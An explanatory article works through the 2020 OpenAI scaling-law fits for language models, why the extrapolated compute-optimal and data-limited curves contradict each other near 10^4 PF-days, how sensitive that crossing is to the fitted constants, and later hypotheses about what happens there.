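# The predicted crossing of compute-optimal and data-limited scaling curves in language models

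## What do the two curves measure?

A scaling law for language models is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how well a model will do from its size, the amount of text it was trained on, or the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known early set comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained Transformers, the neural network design behind most current language models, across six orders of magnitude in size and found that error fell along very regular curves.

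One curve gives the lowest error reachable with a given amount of compute, and the other gives the lowest error reachable with a given amount of text. If both curves are extended far past the experiments, the first drops below the second at somewhere around 10^4 petaflop/s-days of compute. At that point the formulas predict a model better than its training text should allow, so the two curves cannot both be right. Kaplan and colleagues noted this contradiction in their paper.

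### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a word in their data averaged about 1.4 tokens. Training runs text through the network and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability.

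The score is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over the text (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model gives the true token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69 nats. If it spreads probability evenly over 50,257 tokens, its loss is 10.8 nats on every token. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2 nats to choosing among about seven. From here on, "loss" means this average on text the model did not train on, and lower is better.

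Jurafsky and Martin point out that per-token scores are hard to compare between models that use different tokenizers. A loss of 1.7 nats per token depends on both the model and the tokenizer, so Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to the scale constants in their formulas.

Model size, N, is the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding tables, which turn tokens and positions into lists of numbers, because models of different depths then fell on a single line. For a standard Transformer, this gives N ≈ 12 × layers × width². Their smallest model had 768 parameters by this count, which fits one layer of width 8. At that width, the token embedding matrix would add about 400,000 more. The omission hardly matters at a billion parameters.

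Compute, C, follows from N and the number of training tokens, D. For each token, the forward pass through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which calculates the adjustments to the parameters, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. That makes about 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND. The totals are so large that researchers count them in petaflop/s-days, or PF-days. One PF-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* compares the unit to the kilowatt-hour. Training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on one pass through 23 billion tokens takes about 2.4 PF-days.

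An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, and a training run can last for more than one. The standard run in the 2020 paper processed 131 billion tokens, nearly six epochs of the available data. After enough repetition of a small dataset, however, the model overfits, meaning that its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on unseen text starts to rise. The experimenter can remedy this with early stopping, which means ending the run when the loss on unseen text stops falling.

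### Reading a power law

All three of the basic fits have the same form, L(X) = (X_c/X)^α, where X is whichever resource is in short supply. Take logarithms of both sides and this becomes

log L = α log X_c − α log X,

a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent α is the steepness of the line. The constant X_c is the value of X at which the line would reach a loss of exactly 1 nat, far outside anything Kaplan and colleagues trained.

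| Curve | Fitted formula | What limits the loss | Effect of ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| L(N) | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | parameters | loss × 0.84 |
| L(D) | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | tokens | loss × 0.80 |
| L(C_min) | (3.1 × 10^8 PF-days / C_min)^0.050 | compute, spent as well as possible | loss × 0.89 |

For example, the first formula gives a loss of about 2.30 nats for a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so a model of 3 billion should reach 2.18. Each further doubling cuts the loss by the same 5%, which is why power laws are so tempting to extrapolate. Because the gain from each doubling is so small, halving the loss takes about 1,500 times more data if data is the only limit, and about a million times more compute if compute is.

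These formulas predict that the loss will fall to zero as resources grow, which cannot happen because real text is not perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends must eventually level off, though they saw no sign of this in their data. Later work usually adds a constant, the irreducible loss E, and fits the power law to the loss above it. The exponents from these two kinds of fit are not comparable. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that the 0.050 in the table describes total loss, while the exponent of roughly 0.15 from the later Chinchilla study describes only the part above E.

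### The experiments behind the fits

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a scrape of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma. It contained 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens, and they set aside 660 million tokens for testing. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters.

L(N) is the simplest of the three. The researchers trained models of many sizes on the full dataset to near convergence, where further training barely reduces the loss, and plotted final loss against model size N. They saw no overfitting, except possibly in the very largest models.

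For L(D), the data-limited curve, they trained a single model shape (36 layers, width 1,280, about 700 million parameters) on fixed subsets of WebText2, ending each run when the test loss stopped falling. In their data-limited work they also used 10% dropout, which zeroes a random tenth of the network's internal signals at each training step to reduce overfitting. The idea is that a large model, trained repeatedly on the same text until it stops improving, reaches the best loss that amount of text allows.

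The data curve, L(D), rests on less evidence than the compute curve. Dataset sizes in the paper run from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, about three orders of magnitude, compared with eight for compute, and Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the data trend holds over more than two. Their formulas suggest that this is because the model was too small to benefit fully from the largest datasets. L(N) predicts that the loss of a 700-million-parameter model will level off near 2.44 nats, and L(D) reaches that value at about 4.5 billion tokens. With the smallest dataset, an epoch was only 40 parameter updates, and the formula they fitted jointly to model size and data size described those runs badly. That joint fit gave a data exponent of 0.103 rather than 0.095. They also did not tune the dropout rate or try data augmentation, and warned that doing so might change the results.

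The compute-optimal curve is the lower envelope of many models' learning curves, each of which plots one model's loss against the compute used to train it so far. Small models improve quickly and then flatten out, while large models improve more slowly at first, because each token takes more compute, but end at a lower loss. For each amount of compute, the envelope shows the lowest loss that any model reached.

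The raw version had an exponent of 0.057. Kaplan and colleagues thought this was slightly wrong because nearly all their runs used the same batch size, 524,288 tokens, which suited some runs better than others. A batch is the set of tokens that training averages over before each parameter update. The critical batch size is roughly the size at which the random noise in that average equals the signal. Doubling a batch below this size nearly halves the number of updates for little extra compute, while tokens added beyond it are mostly wasted.

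The theory is from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, who showed that a run at exactly the critical size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of data. It lets one estimate C_min, the compute a run would have needed with a very small batch:

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit).

In the 2020 fit, B_crit depends only on the loss and grows as the loss falls. At 4 nats it is about 270,000 tokens, half the batch size used in training, so C_min is only a third of the compute used. At 2.5 nats it is around 2.5 million tokens, and the correction removes less than a fifth of the compute. The correction therefore shifts weak models much further left on the chart than strong ones, which stretches the curve horizontally and lowers its exponent from 0.057 to 0.050. Kaplan and colleagues recommend the corrected curve for predictions.

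Kaplan and colleagues (2020) were "not especially confident" in the correction's formula for the critical batch size, B_crit, outside the range of losses they had explored, and later measurements give some reason for doubt. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) fitted results from hundreds of models and found that B_crit follows the number of training tokens. A law in terms of loss works only along special paths, such as a fixed model size or a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The exponent of 0.050 therefore depends on a formula that probably uses the wrong variable, and a small error in the exponent becomes a large error in predictions that span several orders of magnitude. For *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) restarted two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from saved checkpoints with different batch sizes. In both,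 B_crit began near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. They also found that gradient noise, the proxy McCandlish and colleagues had proposed, can be off by orders of magnitude, but this mostly doesn't affect the 2020 paper, which used direct measurements.

### Dividing up a compute budget

The envelope also records which model touched it at each point, and so how best to split a budget between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found

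N ∝ C_min^0.73 and D ∝ C_min^0.27.

The exponents add up to one because C is proportional to N times D. By their fit, the optimal model at 1 PF-day has about 1.3 billion parameters and trains on about 20 billion tokens. With ten times more compute, the model should be about five times larger and train on not quite twice as much text. With a million times more, the model should be 24,000 times larger and train on about 40 times as much text. Almost all the extra text would go into larger batches, because the number of updates rises only as C_min^0.03.

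The batch correction lowered the exponent on model size considerably. Without it, the exponent was 0.88. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the set-up and found a raw exponent of 0.84 to 0.86 and a corrected one of 0.72, so the original numbers accurately reflect what those training methods produce. That doesn't show that the methods were good, and the Chinchilla study of 2022 put the exponents on model size and data both at about 0.50, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) recounts. The ideal model size is also hard to pin down because, by the 2020 fits, a model anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times that size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

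There was a second route to the allocation. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the learning curves with a formula in two parts,

L(N, S_min) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S_min)^0.76,

where S_min is the number of parameter updates, adjusted for batch size, and S_c is about 2,100. The first part is the loss the model would reach with unlimited training. The second is the part that more training would remove.

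At fixed compute, a model that is 1% larger gets about 1% fewer updates. The first part of the loss, the value the model would eventually converge to, shrinks by 0.077%, while the second part, the excess from stopping early, grows by 0.76%. These changes cancel when the second part is 0.077/0.76, or about 10%, of the first. The best use of a compute budget is therefore to stop training when the loss is still about 10% above its converged value. A model that would converge at 2.30 nats should stop at about 2.53, because any remaining compute would reduce the loss more if it were used to train a larger model.

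Models were usually trained closer to convergence, and Kaplan and colleagues took 2% above the converged loss as typical. They calculated that a run following the 10% rule reaches the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute. The same algebra gives a predicted exponent of 0.71 for model size, close to the 0.73 they read off the envelope. For the loss, the predicted exponent is 0.054 in the main text and 0.052 in the appendix, compared with a fitted value of 0.050.

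A compute-optimal run trains on each token once and stops early, while a run on the data-limited curve can reuse the same tokens until the test loss stops improving. The compute-optimal run should therefore never end with a lower loss than the data-limited one. But because D grows only as C_min^0.27, the fitted formulas predict that it eventually will.

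## How was the crossing calculated, and how precise is it?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the calculation in their 2020 paper, under the heading "Contradictions and a Conjecture". For each compute budget, they worked out how many tokens the best training plan uses, then compared the loss the data curve predicts for that many tokens with the loss the compute curve predicts for that budget. The two losses are equal at roughly 10^4 PF-days. The reasoning is sound, given one assumption, but the number is much less certain because the two curves are nearly parallel and a tiny shift in either one moves the crossing a long way.

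### Why no plan should beat the data curve

One curve is a function of compute and the other of data, so it isn't obvious that they can contradict each other. The blog post *the scaling inconsistency* links them by counting tokens. A training run makes at least one full pass through its dataset, since text the model never saw doesn't count as training data. A run that processed 100 billion tokens therefore had a dataset of at most 100 billion tokens.

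Suppose L(D) is the lowest loss any model can reach with D tokens, regardless of model size or training time. A run that processes D tokens has at most D tokens of unique data, and more data means lower loss, so the run's final loss cannot fall below L(D). If the compute curve predicts a lower loss, something is wrong with the formulas.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up paper, lists three relationships that could break down: L(D), L(C), and the formula for the best model size at each compute budget, which determines how many tokens compute-optimal training uses. At least one of them must fail at or before the crossing, but the argument doesn't show which one, and the failure could come much earlier.

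The predicted crossing depends on L(D) being a true lower bound on the loss. The fitted curve may not be one, because it is based on a single model size and an untuned dropout rate. A better way of training on scarce data would lower the curve and move the crossing to higher compute.

Within the range of the experiments, the bound seems to hold. Henighan and colleagues plotted learning curves for models of small images, 8 or 16 pixels across, against the number of tokens each model had seen. All the curves stayed above L(D), and the larger models' curves came closer to it. For language, they could draw only an approximate version of this plot, because the data curve and the learning curves came from slightly different text and from models with different context lengths (the amount of preceding text a model can use). They estimated the resulting error at about 2% of the loss.

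### From overfitting to an intersection

Kaplan and colleagues began with overfitting. Their joint law for model size and data says that a model trained to convergence needs at least about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to stay within 0.02 nats of the loss it would reach with unlimited text. They chose 0.02 because that was roughly how much the loss varied between runs with different random seeds. The best model size grows as C_min^0.73, so the data needed to keep overfitting under control grows as

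D ∝ N^0.74 ∝ C_min^0.54.

They then worked out how much data the compute-optimal plan actually uses. At the critical batch size the run spends 2C_min, and each token costs 6N operations. If the run never repeats a token, the dataset is

D = 2C_min / 6N ≈ (4 × 10^10 tokens) × C_min^0.26,

with C_min in PF-days. One pass is the fastest the dataset can usefully grow, because any larger dataset would contain text that the run never reached. And 0.26 is far below 0.54. With 100 times more compute, the overfitting rule asks for 12 times more text, while the plan uses only 3.3 times more.

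Kaplan and colleagues concluded that efficient training would eventually run into overfitting even if it never reused any data. "Overfitting" is a slightly odd word here, because a model that sees every token once can't go back and memorise its training text, and its loss on each new batch is as good as a test score. By the 5,000 × N^0.74 rule, compute-optimal training starts to fall short of data somewhere between 0.3 and 4 PF-days, depending on which of the paper's constants one uses, and the experiments already covered budgets of that size. This shortage isn't a contradiction in itself, because the rule describes models trained almost to convergence. Compute-optimal runs stop when the loss is still about 10% above its converged value, so they need less text.

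The contradiction appears only when the data curve is included. L(D) falls as D^−0.095 and the plan's data grows as C_min^0.26, so along the plan the data curve falls as C_min^(−0.095 × 0.26), or about C_min^−0.025. The paper rounds this exponent to −0.03. The compute curve starts higher and falls twice as steeply, as C_min^−0.050, so the two curves must meet.

The numbers below are the values of both formulas along the compute-optimal plan, calculated from the paper's constants and the token formula in its appendix, D = 2 × 10^10 × C_min^0.27.

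| Compute (PF-days) | Tokens in the plan | Loss promised by L(C_min) | Loss allowed by L(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

In the last row, the compute formula promises a loss of 1.33 nats from text that should allow nothing better than 1.49.

Kaplan and colleagues published these values for the crossing:

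- C* ~ 10^4 PF-days
- N* ~ 10^12 parameters
- D* ~ 10^12 tokens
- L* ~ 1.7 nats per token

C* is about 9 × 10^23 floating-point operations. This is the minimum compute, so an actual run at the critical batch size would take twice as much, about 1.7 × 10^24. The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, and the standard training run for a model of that size takes about 14 PF-days. The crossing was therefore roughly 700 times beyond the experiments in both model size and compute, which is nearly three orders of magnitude rather than the "many orders of magnitude" the paper describes.

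The four values are consistent only to the nearest power of ten. On the data curve, a loss of 1.7 corresponds to about 200 billion tokens, not a trillion, and a trillion tokens corresponds to a loss of 1.46. Training a trillion parameters on a trillion tokens would take about 70,000 PF-days, whereas a run at the published crossing should use 20,000. Kaplan and colleagues intended the figures as rough magnitudes, so these discrepancies matter only if one treats 1.7 nats as a measured quantity, such as the entropy of language, which they conjectured it might be.

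### When do the lines cross at all?

Write the compute curve as L ∝ C^−a and the data curve as L ∝ D^−b, and let the plan's data grow as D ∝ C^p. Along the plan, the data curve falls as C^−bp. In the range of the experiments the compute curve lies above the data curve. It can only catch up at higher compute if it falls faster, which requires a > bp, or

p < a/b.

With the 2020 exponents, a/b is 0.050/0.095, or about 0.53. If a plan's data growth exponent is below 0.53, the formulas eventually contradict each other. Above 0.53, the gap between the lines widens as compute grows, and the formulas never contradict each other.

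This threshold is nearly the same as the 0.54 from the overfitting rule because both calculations find how fast data must grow to reach the loss predicted from compute. Under the joint law, the data needed grows as N to the power α_N/α_D, where α_N and α_D are the loss exponents for model size and data. Under the theoretical allocation, N grows as C to the power α_C/α_N, where α_C is the exponent for compute. Multiplying the two powers cancels α_N and leaves α_C/α_D, the same ratio as a/b. The small difference between 0.53 and 0.54 comes from using exponents from different fits.

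Two straight lines on a logarithmic plot meet somewhere unless they are parallel, but whether they meet at higher or lower compute depends on p. A crossing far below the smallest experiment wouldn't be a concern, because the formulas aren't meant to apply there. Henighan and colleagues therefore put it too strongly when they wrote that the intersection was inevitable because two such lines must intersect.

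The threshold also depends on exponents that are uncertain. It drops to 0.49 with the data exponent from the joint fit, 0.103, and rises to 0.57 with the compute exponent of 0.054 that Kaplan and colleagues predicted from their learning-curve formula. This uncertainty doesn't matter for the 2020 plan, because 0.26 is well below all of these values. It would matter for a plan that increased data as the square root of compute, since an exponent of 0.5 falls between 0.49 and 0.57.

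*Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra* (2025) uses the same construction in astronomy, for Transformers that learn to reproduce the output of physical models of starlight. The error falls as D^−1.34 with the number of training spectra and as C^−0.87 with compute, and the compute-optimal amount of data grows as C^0.38. Because 0.38 is below the threshold of 0.87/1.34, or 0.65, the lines cross, at about 3 million spectra and a billion parameters. This too is a long extrapolation. The full dataset had 100,000 spectra, and the compute fit used only runs below 10^17 operations, while by the study's allocation formula the crossing is near 5 × 10^20.

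This kind of crossing can appear wherever most of the extra compute goes to model size, so it isn't specific to language. The image models of Henighan and colleagues behaved the same way, with the best model size growing as C^0.74 and the data therefore as C^0.26.

The image study also shows that once the formulas include an irreducible loss, small differences in its estimated value can qualitatively change the predicted crossing. For 16-by-16-pixel images, the data fit levels off at about 2,013 nats per image and the compute fit at about 2,023, a difference of half a percent. Henighan and colleagues subtracted each curve's own floor before plotting the two together, and they treated the close agreement of the floors as a useful check. But taken literally, the full formulas put the compute curve 10 nats above the data curve at very large scale, so the curves would have to cross back after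 any crossing.

### How far can the crossing move?

Setting the two formulas equal and solving for compute gives

log C* = [α_C log C_c − α_D log(D_c/D_1)] / (α_C − pα_D),

where C_c and D_c are the scale constants of the two curves and D_1 is the number of tokens the plan uses at 1 PF-day. The top of the fraction is the gap between the curves at 1 PF-day, on a logarithmic scale. The bottom is the rate at which the gap closes.

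With the appendix formula for tokens, log₁₀ C* is 0.0986/0.0244, or about 4.05, so the curves cross at a compute C* of about 11,000 PF-days. At 1 PF-day the compute curve is 25% above the data curve. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the ratio of the two curves by only about 5.5%, so it takes about four such increases for them to meet.

The answer is so imprecise because the curves approach each other slowly. The denominator of the fraction is only 0.0244, so any relative error in the height of either curve is raised to the 41st power in C*. A 1% error in one curve near the crossing moves C* by a factor of 1.5, a 5% error by a factor of 7, and a 10% error by a factor of 50. The stellar lines meet at a much wider angle, so a 10% error would move their crossing by only about 30%.

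The loss forecast is much less sensitive than C* to errors in the fitted exponents. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, explain that an error in a fitted exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the fitted range. If the compute exponent were 0.048 or 0.052 instead of 0.050, with the loss at 1 PF-day unchanged, the forecast loss at 10^4 PF-days would change by less than 2%. C*, however, would change to about 26,000 PF-days with an exponent of 0.048 and 5,500 with 0.052.

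The crossing also depends on the allocation exponent. Henighan and colleagues shaded their image plot to show the effect of changing the exponent for model size by 5% in either direction, and described the projections as extremely sensitive to it. For the 2020 language fits, the same change gives a C* of about 3,500 PF-days if the exponent is 5% higher and 53,000 if it is 5% lower, again with the plan's token use at 1 PF-day held constant. C* rises very quickly as the data growth exponent approaches the threshold, and at p = 0.40 it would already be above 10^8 PF-days.

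The paper gives two formulas for the number of tokens the plan uses, 4 × 10^10 × C_min^0.26 in the main text and 2 × 10^10 × C_min^0.27 in the appendix. At 1 PF-day, these give 40 billion and 20 billion tokens. The appendix formula is probably the better one, because two other calculations from the paper's figures give about 22 billion and nothing else in the paper supports 40 billion. The first puts the optimal model size at 1 PF-day, 1.3 billion parameters, into 2C_min/6N. The second multiplies the best batch size, 2 million tokens, by 5,400 updates to get 11 billion tokens, which doubles to 22 billion at the critical batch size.

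Changing the token count by a factor of two changes C* by a factor of 15. Even rounding has a large effect, because a printed value of 2 × 10^10 could stand for anything between 1.5 and 2.5 × 10^10, and over that range C* goes from about 3,600 to 27,000 PF-days.

The crossing also depends on which data curve is used. The joint fit to model size and data implies that, for a very large model, L(D) = (1.8 × 10^13 / D)^0.103. At 20 billion tokens, this curve is about 5% below the one that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to the data runs alone, and at 250 billion tokens it is 7% below. They describe the parameters of the two fits as differing "very slightly", which is reasonable for predicting losses. The fits disagree because of how the experiments were done, but the effect on the crossing is easy to calculate.

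Henighan and colleagues list a later alternative to the compute curve for language, L(C) = (3.47 × 10^8 / C)^0.048, based on the training runs for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. This fit comes from a slightly different text distribution, so combining it with the older data curve is only a rough check.

The following table shows how the crossing changes with each choice. All values outside the first row are calculations from published constants and do not appear in the papers. "Separate" means the data curve with exponent 0.095, and "joint" means the one with exponent 0.103.

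| Tokens used by the plan | Data curve | Compute exponent | C* (PF-days) | D* (tokens) | L* (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2020 | separate | 0.050 | ~10^4 | ~10^12 | ~1.7 |
| 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 | separate | 0.050 | 1.1 × 10^4 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 1.67 |
| 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 | separate | 0.050 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 8.1 × 10^11 | 1.49 |
| 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 | joint | 0.050 | 2.6 × 10^5 | 5.8 × 10^11 | 1.42 |
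| 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 | joint | 0.050 | 3.3 × 10^6 | 2.0 × 10^12 | 1.26 |
| 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 | separate | 0.048 (later fit) | 5.7 × 10^3 | 2.1 × 10^11 | 1.70 |
| 1 × 10^10 × C^0.27 (small batches) | separate | 0.050 | 7.5 × 10^2 | 6.0 × 10^10 | 1.91 |

The last row depends on batch size. Kaplan and colleagues assumed training at the critical batch size, but C_min describes a run with very small batches, which should need only half as many tokens for the same loss. If that is right, the formulas already contradict each other at around 750 PF-days, where a small-batch run would reach a lower loss than the data curve allows, although a critical-batch run would not. The bound still applies to slow runs, even though nobody would train a large model with tiny batches because it would take far too many updates.

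Kaplan and colleagues warned that their values were "highly uncertain" and could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction, depending on the exact exponents. For C*, that means a range of 10^3 to 10^5 PF-days. The estimates in the table range from below 10^3 to above 10^6, so the warning understated the uncertainty. These estimates come from different readings of constants that OpenAI published within a single year, and their spread doesn't account for errors that all the fits might share.

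Across the table, the compute at the crossing (C*) varies by a factor of more than 4,000, the data (D*) by a factor of about 33, and the loss (L*) only between 1.26 and 1.91 nats. This is expected because the curves are so shallow that a large change in compute corresponds to a modest change in loss. But the two ends of the loss range are still very different levels of uncertainty about the next token, equivalent to choosing among 3.5 equally likely options at 1.26 nats and 6.8 at 1.91.

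## What did people expect to happen at the crossing?

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the most obvious interpretation of the crossing was that the scaling laws break down at or before that point. They also conjectured that the crossing marks the scale at which Transformer language models reach their best possible performance. Later that year, Henighan and colleagues suggested that the loss would keep falling, but more slowly, because the supply of text would replace model size as the main limit. Based on this suggestion, one blogger forecast that scaling up on text alone would soon stop being worthwhile.

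### A breakdown or a ceiling

The cautious interpretation follows directly from the contradiction, but it is little help in predicting what a lab would see beyond 10^4 PF-days. The loss could flatten, fall more slowly, or, if the data curve was wrong, keep falling exactly as before.

Kaplan and colleagues noted that models larger than N*, about 10^12 parameters, would need data to grow in a qualitatively different way. They conjectured that models of that size might have already extracted all the reliable information in natural language text, in which case the loss at the crossing would roughly equal the entropy of text. The loss would then level off at or before 1.7 nats, regardless of compute.

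Neither formula implies a ceiling like this. The data curve, L(D), falls by 20% for every tenfold increase in text, on both sides of the crossing. If a lab at the crossing found ten times as much text, the curve would predict a loss of about 1.34 nats instead of 1.67. There would be a ceiling only if the data curve flattened near the crossing, and Kaplan and colleagues had no measurements that showed it flattening.

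### The merging hypothesis

Henighan and colleagues returned to the problem in October 2020, using models of small images. The scaling curves of these models cross in the same way. The best model size for a given amount of compute, C, grew roughly as C^0.7 for images, video, mathematics problems and text, and the researchers expected the same contradiction in all of them.

They explain that a learning curve lies above L(D) because the model sees each passage only once. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly for each passage, and the model would usually learn more from a second or third pass. L(D) is the loss reached when training continues until further passes stop helping. With a perfect training algorithm and a large enough model, a single pass would be enough, and the learning curve would coincide with L(D).

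Henighan and colleagues observed that the learning curves of larger models run closer to the data-limited curve, L(D), and concluded that larger models learn more from each token the first time they see it. If this trend continues, the learning curves eventually merge with L(D), and repeating the data brings no benefit. The compute-optimal curve is the lower envelope of the learning curves, so it would bend near the crossing and then follow L(D).

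This would also explain why the compute curve is steeper. Before the crossing, a larger budget lowers the loss both by adding somewhat more text to the run and by allowing a larger model, which learns a greater share of what the text contains. That share can't exceed 100%. In the 2020 language fits, the extra steepness comes entirely from closing the gap between the two curves. Once the gap is gone, only new text lowers the loss.

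Henighan and colleagues said they did not know for certain how the contradiction resolves, and they left the hypothesis for future work. Their plots also mix the effects of model size and learning efficiency. A small model's loss levels off above L(D) because of its size, however many times the model sees the text. Larger models would therefore come closer to L(D) even if they learned no more efficiently from a first pass. Comparing a single large model's loss after one pass with its best loss after many passes over the same text would separate the two effects.

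*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares the loss from training only on a given amount of fresh text with the loss a model approaches as additional, non-fresh training grows without limit. The gap between the two narrows as models get larger, as the merging hypothesis predicts. But the gap stays wide in settings where models benefit a lot from additional training, so the scale at which the curves effectively merge depends on more than model size.

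### How much slower would progress be?

The effect of a bend depends on how developers divide their compute afterwards. If they kept increasing data as C^0.27, the loss would fall as about C^−0.025, half the earlier exponent. Ten times as much compute would then lower the loss by 6% instead of 11%.

Henighan and colleagues thought the allocation would probably change as well, and that overfitting trends might end up determining it. The 2020 overfitting rule is D ∝ N^0.74. Combined with C ∝ ND, it gives N ∝ C^0.57 and D ∝ C^0.43. The loss would then fall as roughly C^−0.04, or about 9% for each tenfold increase in compute, only slightly slower than before.

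The table compares the possible outcomes at 10^6 PF-days, a hundred times the compute at the published crossing. The last row comes from minimising the loss given by the joint law for model size and data, using the constants from the separate fits. It assumes that a model learns as much from one pass over the data as from many and, as in the 2020 calculation, that training uses the critical batch size.

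| What happens after the crossing | Loss at 10^6 PF-days (nats) |
|---|---|
| The compute curve continues unchanged | 1.33 |
| The loss levels off at the crossing | about 1.7 |
| The curves merge and the 2020 allocation stays | 1.49 |
| The curves merge and the allocation changes | 1.32 |

In the last row, the best model has about 4.6 trillion parameters and trains on 6.3 trillion tokens. Under the 2020 plan, about the same compute would train a model with 31 trillion parameters on only 0.8 trillion tokens. According to the fits, a model can reach a loss of 1.33 nats at this budget if it trains on much more text than the plan calls for.

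With the changed allocation, the contradiction eventually returns because the best loss falls a little more slowly than the compute curve, and the two meet at about 2 × 10^6 PF-days. This estimate is even less certain than the one for the original crossing because the lines are closer to parallel.

### How close was GPT-3?

Henighan and colleagues' approximate plot for language shows the learning curves of the GPT-3 models. The curve for the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 is the lowest and comes closest to L(D), which they drew with a 2% error band.

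The published fits give a rough estimate of how far GPT-3 was from the crossing. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 PF-days and processed 300 billion tokens. The trend fitted to the GPT-3 runs predicts a loss of 1.73 nats for that compute, about 6% above the 1.64 nats that the older data curve predicts for that many tokens. The fit for model size predicts that a model with 1.3 billion parameters would level off at 2.26 nats, 38% above the same point on the data curve.

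GPT-3 was much closer to the data curve than the smaller models were, but the gap was still three times the estimated error. With the data curve from the 2020 joint fit, the gap is 14%. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3 on more text than the 2020 plan recommends. Under that plan, the same compute would train a model of 300 to 500 billion parameters on fewer than 200 billion tokens.

Readers disagreed about how much room this left for larger models. In one online discussion, a commenter compared GPT-3's compute with the predicted crossing at 10^4 PF-days and concluded that GPT-3 was already close to the limit. The commenter wrote that a radically larger model was surely possible, but that data would be the constraint. Others wondered whether the limit applied to language in general or only to strings of 1,024 tokens, the context length in the 2020 experiments.

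One commenter replied that the crossing could fall anywhere from 10^4 to 10^6 and guessed that GPT-3's longer context of 2,048 tokens had moved it higher, since a model can learn more from a passage when it has more of the preceding text. The commenter didn't find it puzzling that a model could overfit during a single pass, because web text is uneven and redundant even after cleaning.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern was more optimistic in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3's release in 2020. Gwern had expected the gains from scale to fade by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and still on the predicted trend, so Gwern thought training models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful. Gwern placed GPT-3 at around 10^3 PF-days on the chart of the two crossing curves, with plenty of room for the loss to fall, especially given how uncertain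 the extrapolation was.

That placement is a little generous, since the same essay gives GPT-3's compute as 3,640 PF-days, less than a factor of three below the published crossing. GPT-3's staying on the trend is also weak evidence about what happens at the crossing, because none of the proposed explanations requires the curve to have bent by that amount of compute.

### From a better extractor to a bigger quarry

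The blogger nostalgebraist, who had explained the original contradiction by counting tokens, found the merging hypothesis persuasive and illustrated it by comparing training to mining. Each piece of text contains a finite amount that a model can learn, and L(D) describes what an unlimited model would learn from D tokens if it trained on them forever. In the analogy, more text is a bigger quarry, and a larger model is a better extractor, which gets more out of the rock on the first attempt. While the extractor is inefficient, upgrading it is the easiest way to get more, but no upgrade can produce more than the quarry holds.

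Under the 10% rule, compute-optimal training stops when the loss is still about 10% above the value the model would converge to. This creates a problem for very efficient models. Suppose a model could reach 1.60 nats by training on its dataset repeatedly. Under the rule, training would stop at 1.76. A very efficient model might pass 1.76 partway through its first epoch and finish that epoch at 1.62. Any model that extracts more from the same text could then lower the loss by only another 0.02 nats, so shifting compute from training to model size would bring almost no benefit.

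In the 2020 formula, the converged loss is what a model would reach with unlimited training on fresh text. The argument uses "converged" slightly differently, because nostalgebraist was thinking of repeated passes over a fixed dataset. Even if a huge model learned perfectly from each token, its loss could still be far more than 10% above what it would reach with unlimited text.

The argument still shows a weakness in the formula. Kaplan and colleagues assumed that the excess loss from stopping early is proportional to the number of updates raised to the power −0.76, so ten times more updates remove 83% of it. But once a model's learning curve has merged with L(D), ten times more text lowers the loss by only 20%. The old trade-off between model size and training time therefore stops applying, though perhaps not exactly at the figure of 10%.

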